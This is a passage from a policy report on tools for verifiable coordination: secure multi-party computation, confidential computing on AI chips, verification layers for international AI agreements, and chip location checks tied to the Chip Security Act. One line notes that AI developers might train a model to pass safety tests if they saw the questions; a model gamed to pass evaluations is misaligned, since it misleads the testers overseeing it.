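Getting even these data was slow. JPMorgan Chase listed its synthetic datasets publicly, but its terms restricted sharing them with the other organisations in the project, and the request was still unresolved after about three months. The contractor now recommends allowing four to six months for commercial data of this kind. A reorganisation at the Department of Veterans Affairs delayed another dataset. After consulting lawyers, the team also concluded that 10 to 11 months was too short to negotiate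 new data-use agreements designed for such techniques.

These delays are only partly evidence about MPC. The team had to look at the data to write its programs, so one member went through the ordinary legal process that MPC is supposed to make easier. But because the project used synthetic data, it did not need the security authorisation that a federal system with real records would need, and getting that authorisation could have added further delay.

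According to America's DataHub, recent projects have shown that MPC can help persuade organisations to share data, but only when there is both technical and administrative alignment. A private company also needs a business reason to involve its lawyers. The Department of Veterans Affairs was easier to persuade because it saw a benefit for veterans and the team had written a one-page summary in the department's own terms. This kind of work counts as deployment investment and costs little compared with new cryptography.

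The project also lacked ready-made software for the linear regression that the study required, although its tools could translate common database queries into MPC automatically. The team could write the regression code quickly only because it included the main developer of the underlying software, whom most statistics offices could not call on. AI tools drafted some of the code and sped up the work considerably, though cryptographers still had to correct it. This is evidence against premise 4 where scarce expertise is the obstacle, but faster coding would not have changed JPMorgan's terms.

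### Which obstacle applies to which task

The obstacles to MPC differ widely between tasks. It is too resource-intensive for some, and institutions hold it back in others.

| Task | Main obstacle | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up figures from a few dozen competitors | Persuading them to take part | A clear benefit for each participant |
| Linking government records | Legal approval and trust in the code | A regulator's decision, code review and agreements that others can reuse |
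| Running an unusual statistical analysis | Scarce cryptographic skill | Ready-made modules, or AI that writes reliable code |
| Matching records that contain spelling mistakes | Computing cost | Better protocols, or cleaning the data first |
| Measuring adverts across billions of records | Computing cost | Better protocols and more machines |
| Matching records where hashing is acceptable | A cheaper alternative | Evidence that the extra protection is worth paying for |

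A protocol that looks for exact matches can't link "Jon Smith" to "John Smith", even if they are the same person and one record has a spelling mistake. Protocols that find near matches exist, but according to America's DataHub they need orders of magnitude more computing resources. The contractor therefore advises data holders to clean and standardise their records before the secure computation.

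The last row reflects a hospital that the contractor approached. It preferred to match patients by comparing hashes of their details, because it knew of a city-wide study that had done so. Hashing gives weaker protection. Unless the hospitals mix in a secret key, an outsider can guess a patient's details, just as a competitor could guess an unprotected bid. The choice may still have been sensible, because a method that other hospitals have used is easier to defend to managers and lawyers. Faster MPC would not have changed the hospital's decision, but a few well-known examples might have. Other substitutes can also reduce demand for MPC, including a trusted intermediary and perhaps, one day, an AI model that both sides trust with their data.

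MPC also leaves the parties to decide which results are safe to publish. The contractor expects most statistical uses to need noise added to the results or another safeguard, so lawyers would have to approve a second technique.

### Why companies use it to protect keys

MPC has spread furthest in protecting secret keys, a use that requires no agreement between organisations. Companies use these keys to sign software updates, approve payments or prove a website's identity. Archer and colleagues cite the 2016 theft of bitcoin worth $72 million from the exchange Bitfinex as an example of the losses a compromised key can cause.

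The traditional way to protect cryptographic keys is with a hardware security module, a special-purpose computer that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. Banks rely on these machines, but the machines are expensive, and a company has to buy enough of them to handle its busiest hour. Many also can't add new encryption methods through a simple software update.

MPC lets a company split the key between two or more ordinary machines, perhaps with different cloud providers. When the company needs a signature, the machines compute it jointly without reassembling the key. A thief then has to break into all the required machines. Some products also change the parts regularly, so a part stolen last month is useless today. Smart and colleagues report many commercial deployments of this kind by 2023.

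Key protection avoids several of the usual obstacles. One company owns the key and all the machines, so it doesn't need a data-sharing agreement or a partner who has adopted the same tool. A key is also tiny compared with a tax database, so Unbound Tech, one of the vendors, could use protocols that need more computation but keep the key safe even if an intruder takes over one of the two machines and makes it break the protocol's rules. Existing software can use Unbound's product with little change because the product accepts the same standard commands as a hardware module. Customers were already paying for key protection and could compare the price directly.

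Secure multi-party computation found a market in protecting cryptographic keys because the calculation is small, buyers had an urgent problem, and there was a standard way to connect the product. None of that required better AI. Two rivals who want to compare secret records still have to negotiate an agreement, but they can now hire engineers and buy software from an industry that makes its money protecting keys.

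## Hardware attestation and devices that monitor AI chips

Customers already pay for hardware attestation, as they do for the software that protects keys. Cloud companies rent out AI chips with confidential computing, which combines attestation with a trusted execution environment and encrypts data entering and leaving that environment. A hospital can use it to run a language model on patient records without letting the cloud company's staff read them.

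Two rival states would want attestation to check what each other's chips are doing. They would need chips that can withstand attacks by a hostile government, or separate devices that monitor the chips from outside. Nobody has shown that today's chips are secure enough for this, and most of the monitoring devices are still designs or prototypes.

### What the protection costs

Google Cloud rents out confidential machines with NVIDIA's H100 processor. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a Mozilla company, ran two language models on one of these machines, with and without the confidential-computing protection. They advise anyone planning a similar service to start with 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity.

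*Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a use that is closer to coordination. The UK AI Security Institute piloted AI safety evaluation under confidential computing with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The technology can hide a developer's model from the tester and the test questions from the developer, who might otherwise train the model to pass. Huawei, Google and the British chip designer Graphcore have also built or announced confidential computing for their AI chips.

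Measurements of the overhead of confidential computing vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found a small penalty on the H100, which shrank as the machine handled more text at once. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger one when the machine kept swapping models in and out of memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that the overhead on the newer B200 varied greatly with the software settings.

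| Measurement | Chip | Task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek | H100 | Running language models | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Running two language models in the cloud | 10–17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Swapping models in and out of memory | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Running models with well-configured software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Running models with standard software | 30–40% |
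| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training a model on eight chips | 10–13% |

Throughput is the amount of work a machine finishes per second. Wang et al. and Martínez Ibarra et al. reported how much faster the unprotected machine was than the protected one, so the figures in their papers (up to 21 and 70 per cent, respectively) are higher than those in the table.

The protection barely slows the calculations, but it adds time whenever data or instructions enter or leave the chip, because the machine has to encrypt them. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one instruction to the B200 took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. In an artificial test with about 181 instructions per step, the protected machine took 2.4 times as long when the software sent them one by one, but only 4 per cent longer when it bundled them. A company with good engineers can therefore avoid most of the slowdown when running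 a model.

Training is harder to speed up this way because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data, which the B200 also encrypts. The figure of 10 to 13 per cent comes from eight chips in one machine, while the largest training runs use thousands of chips in many machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. They work at Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in low figures, although they compared each protected run with an unprotected one on the same hardware.

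Even an overhead of 40 per cent is small compared with that of zero-knowledge proofs, which can take about 1,000 times as long as the training step they prove. Overhead is therefore unlikely to stop rivals from using confidential computing to check each other. But these measurements don't show whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid did not test it against attacks, and Wang and colleagues ran their machine with one of its security features switched off.

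### Why rivals need stronger security than cloud customers

A cloud company that spied on its customers would risk losing them, and most customers are willing to trust NVIDIA, which has no stake in any dispute between them and the cloud company. Neither safeguard works well between states. If the United States wanted to check Chinese data centres full of Huawei chips, the chips' designer and manufacturer and the data centres' operators and users might all be acting for the Chinese government, so a signed report from one of the chips would prove little. If the chips came from NVIDIA instead, China might suspect that the American government had hidden something in them.

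The owner also has physical access to the chips. Researchers with such access have defeated commercial protections of this kind, and a government could spend far more on an attack than they did.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that Baker and colleagues published with the research organisation RAND in July 2025, identifies the security of AI chips as a major concern. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. Hardware security researchers told them that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. One expert said it was very hard to persuade these companies to give up speed for security. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related functions.

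Owners can fix some flaws with new software, but flaws in the silicon usually remain until someone replaces the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. At the same price, replacing them all would cost about $600 billion.

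Better chips would not be enough if the rival could not inspect them. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could take apart a random sample, but they would need to compare it with the design, and chip designs are among the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

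Harack and colleagues still see a role for existing confidential computing if both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Cameras and guards would partly make up for the chip's weakness against an owner who wants to open it, but they would remove much of the appeal of attestation, which is that nobody has to visit the machine.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues consider agreements about large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of chips for months. The verifier has to determine whether the other side produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims, and whether they have the required properties, such as a passing result on a safety test. The verifier also has to determine whether the other side has declared all the work done in its known data centres, and whether it has any secret ones.

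They describe six layers of verification. A verifier could in principle use any one of them to answer all four questions, and using several would protect the verifier if one failed.

| Layer | Evidence for the verifier | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Exists commercially, but needs research to withstand states |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Needs research, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
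| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use, to compare with declared work | Needs research on how to interpret them |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Admissions or contradictions from staff | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already exists |

**Chip features.** Ordinary attestation shows what a chip is running at one moment, but an agreement about training needs a complete history. Baker and colleagues suggest building one with secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a record of every job and prevent the operator from deleting any of these records. They would give the verifier a more detailed view than any other layer, but only if the system software can recognise a disguised forbidden job.

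A **network tap** is a device on the cables between machines that copies some of the data passing through. Analysts compare this sample with the traffic they would expect from the declared work. Some connections are packaged together with the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign their products before a tap could copy everything the chips exchange. The verifier must also be able to read the data, but confidential computing on the B200 encrypts the traffic between chips, which makes it unreadable to the verifier unless the operator shares the key.

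The two sides also have to trust the device that records the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic without relying on any single processor that both sides trust. The design is schematic, so someone still has to build it and test whether it can keep up with a working data centre.

An analog sensor such as a power meter can help show that an operator's account of its chips' work is incomplete, though it can't show which model a chip is training. The verifier first reruns randomly chosen parts of the declared work on computers that both sides guard. If the results match, it adds up all the declared work and compares the total with what the chips could have done.

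Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. The operator declares jobs that used 6.8 million, and the repeated samples match. The verifier then has to decide whether a forbidden training run could fit into the other 400,000, and whether the power readings suggest that the chips were idle during those hours.

The declared jobs are hard to measure exactly. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10^25 operations on paper may therefore take 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. An operator who falsely claimed to have repeated calculations could use a third of the chips' work for something else. The verifier needs a good estimate of how efficiently each job should run, but nobody yet has a method that works reliably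 against a government trying to mislead the verifier.

**People.** The last three layers need little new technology. Hundreds of people usually know about a large AI project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 listed 529, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. A state that wanted to break an agreement would have to keep all the relevant staff quiet or use a small group it trusted.

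Baker and colleagues note that AI could reduce the number of people needed to develop AI, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. The order in which AI capabilities arrive could matter even though the tool itself needs no AI, because automation might weaken the layers that are ready now before the technical ones can replace them.

### What still has to be built or worked out

Baker and colleagues list 14 selected research and infrastructure tasks for the technical layers. Sorting them by the main kind of work shows that the phrase "unsuitable hardware" leaves out much of what is needed. A few tasks fit more than one row.

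| Kind of work | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Design secure chip features that outsiders can inspect; make suitable network taps; make suitable sensors; build tamper-proof enclosures for servers |
| Software | Identify a chip's real work even if someone has disguised it; compare network traffic with declared work; detect code and data made to fool repeated runs; predict a job's efficiency and power use; compare a scanned chip with its design |
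| Organisation | Get the secure designs into leading AI chips; build small computing clusters that both sides can guard; fund research; run pilots; have experts attack the results |

Even with perfect taps and sensors, the five software tasks would still need to be done. A tap that records all the traffic in a data centre is of little use if nobody can tell from the recording whether the operator trained a forbidden model.

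The organisational tasks look more like the barriers that delayed older security tools. A chip company has little reason to adopt a slower, more open design for an agreement that does not exist. A government could change this by paying for the design or by buying only chips that use it.

### How long it might take

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long it would take to design and implement each of several dozen mechanisms. The estimates date from November 2024.

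| Mechanism | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Registers of chips and visits to count them | Less than 1 year |
| Sensors for power use or network traffic | 1–2 years |
| Inspectors who read the operator's code | 1–2 years |
| Trusted execution environments secure enough for verification | 1–4 years |
| Repeating parts of declared training runs | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years |
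| A tamper-proof monitoring device attached to each chip | 2–5 years |
| Chips that refuse any job the verifier has not approved | 2–5 years |

In the table, Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want the mechanisms as badly as the United States wanted security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures, which they produced quickly. Without that political will, the work could take much longer or never start.

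This makes the estimates useful for the counterfactual test. Weak demand may be the first obstacle to chip monitoring, as it is to warhead verification, but even if demand became strong overnight, the more advanced mechanisms would still be years away.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about some of the hardware. They think companies might design, build and install devices outside the chips with as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. They judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute if an agreement started today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

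The forecasts of several months and of two to five years differ partly because they are for different devices. A simple recorder on a network cable is much easier to make than a tamper-proof box that can monitor or disable the chip inside it. Harack and colleagues also acknowledge many open questions about how difficult and expensive it would be to use network devices on a large scale, and how long it would take. The forecasts are not fully independent, because Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, as did Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the RAND paper.

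There has been some progress since the first of these forecasts. In 2024, according to Scher and Thiergart, NVIDIA's confidential computing worked only with a single H100. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid could run it across eight B200s. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to make this possible, because cloud customers wanted to protect models too large for one chip.

Progress has been slower on features that only a treaty would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still places the mechanisms that treaties most need at the research stage. These include on-chip meters that record how much computing the chip has done, proofs of how a model was trained, and remote off-switches. Commercial demand may therefore improve attestation without producing the parts that matter most to rivals.

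Governments could also avoid some of the research by giving inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to prevent large training runs without reading any code. Inspectors would arrange the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and only slow ones between groups. To train a model together, the groups would have to exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, while a long written answer to a user is a few kilobytes. The slow connections would let the answers through but make ordinary large-scale training impractical.

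This needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus inspections and cameras, and Scher and Thiergart think it could be ready within two years. But new training methods that exchange less data could defeat it, and the limits might also block permitted uses such as generating video. Unsolved research therefore mainly holds back governments that want to verify detailed rules while keeping their code and models secret. Governments that would accept intrusive inspections could start earlier, but rivals are likely to insist on secrecy.

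### New chips or devices added to old ones

A security feature inside a chip spreads only as fast as owners buy new chips. Suppose every AI chip sold from now on has the feature, and the total number of AI chips doubles each year. If nobody throws any chips away, half of them will have the feature after one year and 87.5 per cent after three.

The percentage overstates how complete the change is, because all 10 million old chips still exist after three years. A state needs only a small fraction of them for a large secret project, and better training methods may let it do more with the same chips. Coverage will remain incomplete until the old chips wear out or their owners give them up or retrofit them.

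The new chips also take time to design. Scher and Thiergart suggest that building the full set of monitoring and tamper-proofing functions into AI chips themselves would take three to five years. A feature that isn't ready when engineers settle the design of one generation has to wait for the next. Funding research, rather than factories, could prevent such a delay.

Retrofitting avoids this wait. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, designed only to confirm a chip's location, would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install. The processor can be simpler and slower than the AI chip it monitors. According to Harack and colleagues, manufacturers could make such devices in older factories, where both sides could supervise the work.

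Manufacturers would still have to make 20.2 million devices to provide one for each chip that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Using one for each rack of 64 chips would reduce that to about 316,000, but the measurements would be less precise. Installers would also have to find the chips first. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner, but someone who knows the owner does not always know which building the chips are in.

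New chips and retrofits work best together. Devices added to existing chips could cover most of them within a few years, and features built into new chips would gradually make those devices less important. But both approaches depend on research that is still unfinished. If millions of enclosures had the same flaw, governments would have to repair or replace them all.

### Money and pilots

Funding has been small compared with the task. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic organisation, granted $4.1 million for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are secure processors that monitor or restrict AI chips. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, announced a further $2 million to $10 million in 2025. Even the maximum total, $14.1 million, would buy only about 470 H100s at the price Baker and colleagues use.

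Nobody appears to have published a comparable total for 2026. Attestable raised $20 million in August, more than both earlier sums combined, but for zero-knowledge proofs rather than devices that monitor chips. Its investors can hope to earn their money back from commercial customers, while treaty verification may have no customers until governments negotiate a treaty.

Political interest has grown. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This request weakens the argument that nobody wants the tools, though it is not an agreement between governments.

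Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The system checks declared work by running it again. Because rounding makes exact matches rare, the pilot includes DiFR, a method for judging whether a model's output is close enough to a trusted rerun. Amodo is also working on power analysis, tap design, and ways to wipe a chip's memory so that nothing undeclared stays there.

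Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification mechanisms. The team chooses its own tests and publishes the results, including failures. The project combines two steps that the RAND paper places in sequence, since the attackers can find flaws while the designers can still correct them cheaply.

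The same post contains the companies' descriptions of their own projects, but no results for either. Amodo's pilot covers one rack, and its operators have no reason to sabotage it. Even a complete success would not show whether the method works in a data centre with 100,000 chips whose owner is trying to cheat. Lucid's attackers provide a test closer to those conditions, so their first published results will be better evidence than the existence of either pilot.

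Export controls could also provide practice in verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that the United States could use similar checks to find out where exported chips are and who uses them, and that this would test mechanisms for later agreements. An exporting country can make such checks a condition of sale without waiting for a treaty.

### What "unsuitable hardware" includes

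Premise 1, that the tools' core functions work without better AI, clearly holds for hash functions and for the secure multi-party computation (MPC) in the Danish beet auction. Confidential computing also works well enough for cloud customers. But rival states need a reliable check on chips that a hostile government owns and may have designed, and nobody has yet shown that such a check works, with or without better AI.

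Baker and colleagues give premise 1 some support, but for chip monitoring it is still a forecast. They planned most of their technical checks as fixed programs, in case AI auditors were unavailable, and found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. This suggests that better AI may not be necessary. But a plausible answer can fail once someone builds it, and they expect people to be able to get around the technical layers until the research has made substantial progress.

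Premise 3 needs a similar correction, because "unsuitable hardware" covers unfinished designs and unsolved software problems as well as slow installation. Confidential computing is held back partly by owners who are slow to install existing devices, but network taps, sensors and secure AI chips also need further design and software work. A funder who paid only for installation could end up with millions of devices that a determined government knows how to fool. Investment may still bring these tools into use sooner than faster AI progress would, but much of the money would have to go to research first.

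## Tracking the location of AI chips, 2025 to 2026

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still get them there through companies in other countries. Since 2025, members of Congress have tried to require exporters to check where their chips end up. Such a check needs little new technology, so it is a useful case for studying what gets a working tool adopted.

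### How a delay becomes a distance

GPS is an unreliable way to locate chips because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and a smuggler can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative relies on timing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a scheme in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, or ping, and times the reply. As in attestation, the chip has to sign a fresh random number with its secret key.

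No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. The message goes to the chip and back, so if the answer arrives after *t* seconds, the distance *d* to the chip can be at most

*d* ≤ 300,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be on Hainan island or the Chinese mainland, which are both more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres. A careful verifier would still use the vacuum speed, in case a smuggler has a faster link.

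An owner can delay a chip's answer but can't make it arrive sooner. A smuggler might leave a computer in Malaysia to pass the questions on to a chip in China, but the round trip to China would still delay the answer. Stealing the chip's secret key would work better, because an ordinary computer in Malaysia could then answer in the chip's place. The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key from an owner who can open it.

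A slow answer proves little about where a chip is. An answer that takes 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometres of the landmark, a range that includes both Malaysia and Shanghai, and a busy network could easily cause that delay. The time the chip takes to sign its answer also widens the range, and the verifier can subtract that time only if it is sure that nobody could sign faster. Pings can therefore rule out that a chip is in China but can't confirm that it is there. They work best when the landmarks are close to the data centres.

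No part of this method requires AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed it in 2024. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In June 2025, CNAS, another think tank, recommended that chip designers add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China (CNAS 2025).

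### Pings and inspections compared

In September 2026, CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, published a more cautious study, *Tracking AI Chips*. It judges ways of locating chips by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concludes that pings and physical inspections are the most feasible. It also rates pings as more robust than other geolocation methods, inventory software, mail-in inspections and video inspections.

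An inspector can see whether a chip is in the rack, which no ping can show. But inspections become expensive as the number of sites grows. Visiting 500 data centres once a month would take 6,000 visits a year, while a landmark can ping a chip every hour at almost no extra cost. CSET finds pings more cost-effective and better suited to a growing number of chips. It recommends running pings centrally and sending inspectors to follow up leads.

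The inspectors would have many alarms to check, because a chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also be broken or disconnected. Most alarms would probably be false, as with unsigned email. Even a true alarm may come only after the chip has left the country.

CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". This sounds less optimistic than the 2024 IAPS estimate, which covered only software, whereas CSET also wants an independent operator and inspections. CSET expects the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that they have significant shortcomings, which limit their net value and which it thinks have received too little attention.

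CSET advises regulators to let each company responsible for chips choose its own method at first, so that industry can develop and test several. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, could then require the best of them or leave the choice open. One body would keep track of where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports.

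### From an optional tool to a requirement

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists regular location checks through a server as one possible mechanism. The bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips.

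The bill's supporters said the technology already existed. Others worried about the effect on sales. One critic told Marketplace (2025) that many potential buyers would rightly be uncomfortable with this level of surveillance.

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool that December, later sold as Fleet Intelligence. It presented the tool as optional software to help data centres find overheating or faulty chips, not to catch smugglers, and stressed that its chips contained no hardware tracking technology. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but smugglers could choose not to install it.

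In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. The same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The committee's text set fairly low technical requirements. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a clause that gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a mechanism, using techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. Regular on-site audits would be enough if the department chose them. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, sensibly objects that an owner can move the evidence before the auditors arrive unless the visits are random or at very short notice.

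Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May and is free. A small program on each server sends data about the server's chips to a service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia, the tool also performs attestation daily or on demand, though not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

Political pressure rose sharply in November, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of a customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China. On 12 November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet the bill's requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, Foster remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He added they had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond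 to the magazine's questions about his account.

On 30 November, the day before its chief executive was due to answer questions in the House, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI computing power, to use Fleet Intelligence. The providers would use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they had and where. Nvidia also promised to continue its own checks at customers' sites. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

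Nvidia's announcement gave no start date and did not explain how the tool would establish a chip's location in an audit, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. It also did not say what would happen to a provider that refused, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses communication delays, but Nvidia's own descriptions don't mention them, so it is too early to treat the requirement as the ping system that CSET recommends.

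The tool also covers few chips so far. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate, even if all of them are frontier chips.

### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act was not law as of 3 December 2026. Its best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress nearly always passes. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence act by mid-October. The Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (11 November 2026). The Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers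 but had not endorsed them.

By 1 December lawmakers were circulating revised wording, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the bills involved. Two days later the head of an advocacy group told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65 per cent (*Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026). That is one campaigner's guess, and there is reason for caution because another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the final defence act a year earlier (The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

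### What the case says about the bottleneck

The sequence supports the view that institutions, rather than AI, held this tool back. The method was public in 2024. Nvidia had monitoring software a year before it required anyone to use it, and the location and identity checks, as Nvidia describes them, don't depend on a new AI capability. The change in November 2026 was that leaving the tool optional became more politically damaging.

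The timing of the announcement makes pressure from Congress a more likely reason for the change that month than a planned rollout. Nvidia might still have required the tool eventually. It had been generally available for only six months, and companies often test a product on volunteers before they make it compulsory.

This case gives less support to the claim that spending on deployment is what matters. If IAPS was even roughly right about the price, Nvidia could have paid for the software many times over. Its customers had little reason to want the software, because proof of a chip's location mainly benefits the American government. Nvidia partly got around this by combining the proof with fault monitoring, which customers do want, but that attracts honest customers and not smugglers, whereas a mandate can reach both. Outside funders could probably have been most useful here by paying for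 studies and draft rules that were ready when politicians wanted them. That is still investment in deployment, but it is inexpensive.

AI progress by a Chinese rival, DeepSeek, also indirectly helped create the demand for location checks, even though the checks themselves need no AI. The Chip Security Act was a response to concerns that a House committee had raised in a report on DeepSeek. The committee concluded that the company had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model.

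The two public claims about feasibility deserve little weight, since the industry association wanted to stop the bill and Foster wants to pass it. Nvidia's decision to require the tool is better evidence that companies can deploy some kind of location check, but it doesn't show that the check would work against a smuggler who opens the chips.

### One side checking the other

This is also easier than mutual monitoring between rivals. The United States can make tracking a condition of sale because an American company supplies the chips. China has not agreed to any of this, and it gets no matching information about chips in American data centres. Nvidia's tool also can't report on any Huawei chips that China uses.

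Trust would also be harder to arrange. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to Nvidia, and even CSET's independent operator would need a certificate from the US government. These arrangements may satisfy a cloud company in Malaysia that wants to keep buying chips, but two rival states would need landmark servers they could both inspect and chips whose keys neither could copy.

They would probably also want to know what the chips were doing, which location doesn't reveal. A 2025 critique in Tech Policy Press pointed out that a chip in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Commerce Department had to address this with a separate rule, in force since 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres in any country if the centres rent more than a set amount of computing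 power to companies with headquarters in China (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)).

Finding a diverted chip doesn't stop it from working. The Chip Security Act contains a clause saying it can't be read as requiring a "kill switch" to turn chips off, according to *The Chip Security Act* by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could operate. Such a rule would give the United States more power over other countries' computers, which would give those countries more reason to buy chips elsewhere.

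## The case that better AI is what is missing

A location check uses a formula to work out how far away a chip is. But many agreements between rivals depend on questions that no formula can answer, such as whether a safety test was thorough enough. AI systems might one day answer such questions without revealing either side's secrets. If the most useful coordination tools are ones that do this, premise 1 fails, because those tools don't work yet.

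Two other arguments support the view that AI progress is central. AI may make the tools so cheap to build and check that the obstacles in premise 3 disappear, which would contradict premise 4. It may also find flaws in tools already installed, so that money spent on deployment buys less than it seems to.

### Agreements that need judgement

Suppose two AI developers agree not to release a model until it has had adequate safety testing. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) can compare their test scores, because a programmer can write the comparison as additions and multiplications. Nobody can define "adequate" that way, so an expert would have to read the test reports, and neither developer wants the other's expert to see its reports.

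Forethought's design sketches propose an AI auditor for such cases. The two parties hire it together and agree on its questions. It reads one party's records, asks for anything that seems missing, and sends both parties its conclusions. It also reports how complete its access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. Its copy of the records is then wiped.

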